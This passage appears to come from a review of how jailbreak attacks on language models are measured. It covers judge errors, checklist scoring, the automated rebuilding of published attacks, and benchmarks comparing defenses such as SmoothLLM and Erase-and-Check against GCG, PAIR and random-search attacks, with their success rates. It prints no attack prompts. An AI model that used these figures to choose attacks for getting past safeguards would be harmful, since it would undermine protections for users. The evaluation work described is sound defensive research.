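Even with identical settings, results from small sets of prompts can vary considerably by chance. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes in 150 attempts are compatible with a true rate of 42% to 58%. Papers they reviewed used as few as 40 prompts. If a defense lowers successes from 75 to 60 out of 150, a comparison that treats the two runs as separate samples can't rule out chance. Running both conditions on the same prompts and counting how many outcomes change in each direction would be a more sensitive test.

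### Scoring against a checklist

Huang and colleagues surveyed 37 jailbreak studies and concluded that vague definitions of success cause many scoring errors. They wrote a checklist for each of 200 harmful questions, listing the specific items or steps that would help an attacker. The judge only checks which of these appear in the answer, and the score is the share it finds.

On this scale, attacks with published success rates above 90% scored much lower. The best, AutoDAN, averaged 29% over the two models it could run on. But an answer that covers half the checklist scores 50%, while an ordinary ASR would count it as a full success or a full failure. The questions and target models also differed from those in the original papers. The fall from 90% to about 30% therefore doesn't measure how much the earlier judges inflated success rates.

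The team compared judges on five types of failed answer that might fool them, using another language model to find the examples. Of the answers that only rephrased the question, HarmBench's scoring method, run on the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3, wrongly counted 64% as successful jailbreaks. Keyword matching for refusals wrongly counted 88%, and the checklist method 5%. The definition of failure favors the checklist method, since answers of these types generally contain none of the items on its list.

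With the checklist, the variance in scores between judge models was also about 82% lower than with each of three earlier scoring systems. Any checklist would reduce the variance somewhat, because averaging several yes-or-no decisions smooths out individual mistakes. Better evidence comes from 700 answers that two experts labelled independently. The main judge model agreed with one expert 97% of the time and with the other 95%, and the experts agreed with each other 93% of the time.

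The drawback is that someone has to write and review a checklist for every question. Huang and colleagues also tested only models without added defenses, so it is unknown how well the method works on answers from defended models.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A researcher who can't write checklists can measure the judge's errors and adjust for them. Gao suggests multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, as do Schwinn and colleagues. This helps with the rate for an undefended model. In the earlier example, the HarmBench classifier gave 49% for a true rate of 40%, and the correction lowers that to about 41%.

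Multiplying both rates by the same number does not correct a reported reduction, because the relative cut stays the same. Here it stays at 60%, when the true cut was 90%, and the corrected rate for the defended model is 16%, four times the true rate of 4%. The judge's precision falls as harmful answers become rarer, so it needs to be estimated separately for each condition.

Solving the formula above for the true rate gives a better correction:

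true ASR = (measured ASR − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

It recovers both 40% and 4% in the example, provided the two error rates apply to both conditions. If a defense changes the style of the answers, researchers have to measure the error rates again with the defense on.

Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defense. This would reveal a badly broken judge, but it can't measure the judge's recall well on a strongly defended model. If 4% of the answers are harmful, a random sample of 100 contains about four harmful ones, too few to tell a recall of 90% from one of 50%. Checking answers that the judge marked as safe may be more useful. If people read 300 of these and find no harm, harmful answers probably make up less than about 1% of all those marked as safe. The readers shouldn't know which answers came from the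 defended model.

Schwinn and colleagues offer another remedy, a set of requests whose answers judges score more consistently. This should reduce noise, but if subtle harms such as propaganda are harder to judge, the set would leave them out and so narrow the definition of harm.

### Rebuilding thirty attacks

Researchers who test a defense often have to rewrite the attacks from published descriptions. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) automates this work. One language-model agent plans the program from the attack's paper, a second writes it, and a third compares the code with the plan. The system then runs the attack with the original dataset and target model and, where possible, the original judge.

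Over 30 attacks, the rebuilt versions' success rates averaged only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, because large gaps in both directions cancelled out. Individual gaps ranged from 16 points below to 20 points above, and the mean absolute gap was 5.7 points. Twelve attacks were off by more than five points, and six of those by more than ten.

Some of this is probably chance. If two teams each tested 100 separate requests with a true ASR of 85%, their results would typically differ by about four points. Chance is less likely to explain the largest gaps.

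A repair step also raised the average. When a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short of the published rate, another agent looked for the cause and revised the code. The system kept the revision unless it fell further below the published rate. It made no repairs when an attack exceeded the published rate. Without the repairs, the average would have been roughly 1.5 to 2 points below the published rates, which is still close. But the repaired attacks aren't independent replications, because the system used the published results to choose which versions to keep.

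Rebuilt attacks tended to be weaker without the original code. The 22 attacks with official code averaged 2 percentage points above their published success rates, while the eight built from the paper alone averaged 4.5 points below. Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five attacks both ways. Their mean success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. For one attack, the two versions differed by almost 49 points. A team that rebuilds an attack from its description may therefore test its defense against a weaker version, which would make the defense look better than it is.

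Jailbreak Foundry doesn't yet test defenses. Fang and colleagues list defense modules as future work in their conference slides. The same problem probably affects rebuilt defenses, since re-runs of steering methods gave conflicting results, but nobody has measured it on this scale.

### Replaying attacks from an archive

JailbreakBench (Chao et al., 2024) archived the attack prompts along with the models' answers, the verdicts and the settings. Other researchers can replay these prompts without rebuilding the attack, and can score the old answers with a new judge.

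It is the only project described here that re-tests inference-time defenses. The table lists some of its attack success rates. Erase-and-Check deletes parts of the prompt and has Llama Guard check what remains. The random-search attack combines a hand-written template with an automatically tuned string.

| Attack and target model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
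| GCG on Vicuna | 80% | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| PAIR on Vicuna | 69% | 55% | 69% | 0% |
| Random search on Llama-2 | 90% | 0% | 73% | 25% |
| Random search on GPT-4 | 78% | 56% | 70% | 10% |

Erase-and-Check gave the most consistent protection. SmoothLLM again did well against GCG and poorly against PAIR's prose prompts. The benchmark accepts adaptive attacks, but these results come only from static ones, which were generated against the unprotected models and then replayed against the defenses.

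Archived prompts also become outdated. These date from 2023 and 2024, and the popular role-play template among them already failed on every request to Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Replaying it on those models would not show whether a defense works.

### MLCommons keeps its attacks secret

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark meant to stay current. The team sorted known single-message attacks into eight categories by how they work and included at least one from each. The attacks come from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions. For each attack, the team tried the documented variants on about 15 development prompts and three models, and kept those that worked best according to human and automatic judges. They also replaced invalid or incomplete attack prompts.

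The team couldn't always reproduce the published success rates. They suggest that the original papers used looser definitions of success or older, weaker models, and that some attacks don't transfer well to other models.

The final test used 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm, on eight open-weight models. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the disguised ones. Both conditions used the same requests, so differences in what was requested don't affect the comparison.

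The main weakness is the judge, which missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones in a set of 859 labelled answers. Those rates can't apply to the whole benchmark. If the judge had flagged 37.9% of the benchmark's safe answers, the measured unsafe rate would have been at least 37.9% even if every answer were safe, and it was lower than that. The labelled set must therefore contain harder cases than the benchmark, so its error rates can't be used to correct the published results. One person labelled most of the set, and it has no examples of two attacks that the team added later.

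Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to attacks than to plain requests. They may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests. The judge may also have failed to decode some answers. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which explanation is right.

The team keeps the exact attacks secret so that developers can't train models to resist them specifically. Outside researchers therefore can't test their own defenses against these attacks, although authorised reviewers can inspect them. The benchmark could test a defense by running the same model with and without it. Maple and colleagues expect systems with added safeguards to do better than models alone, but this first version didn't test any such systems.
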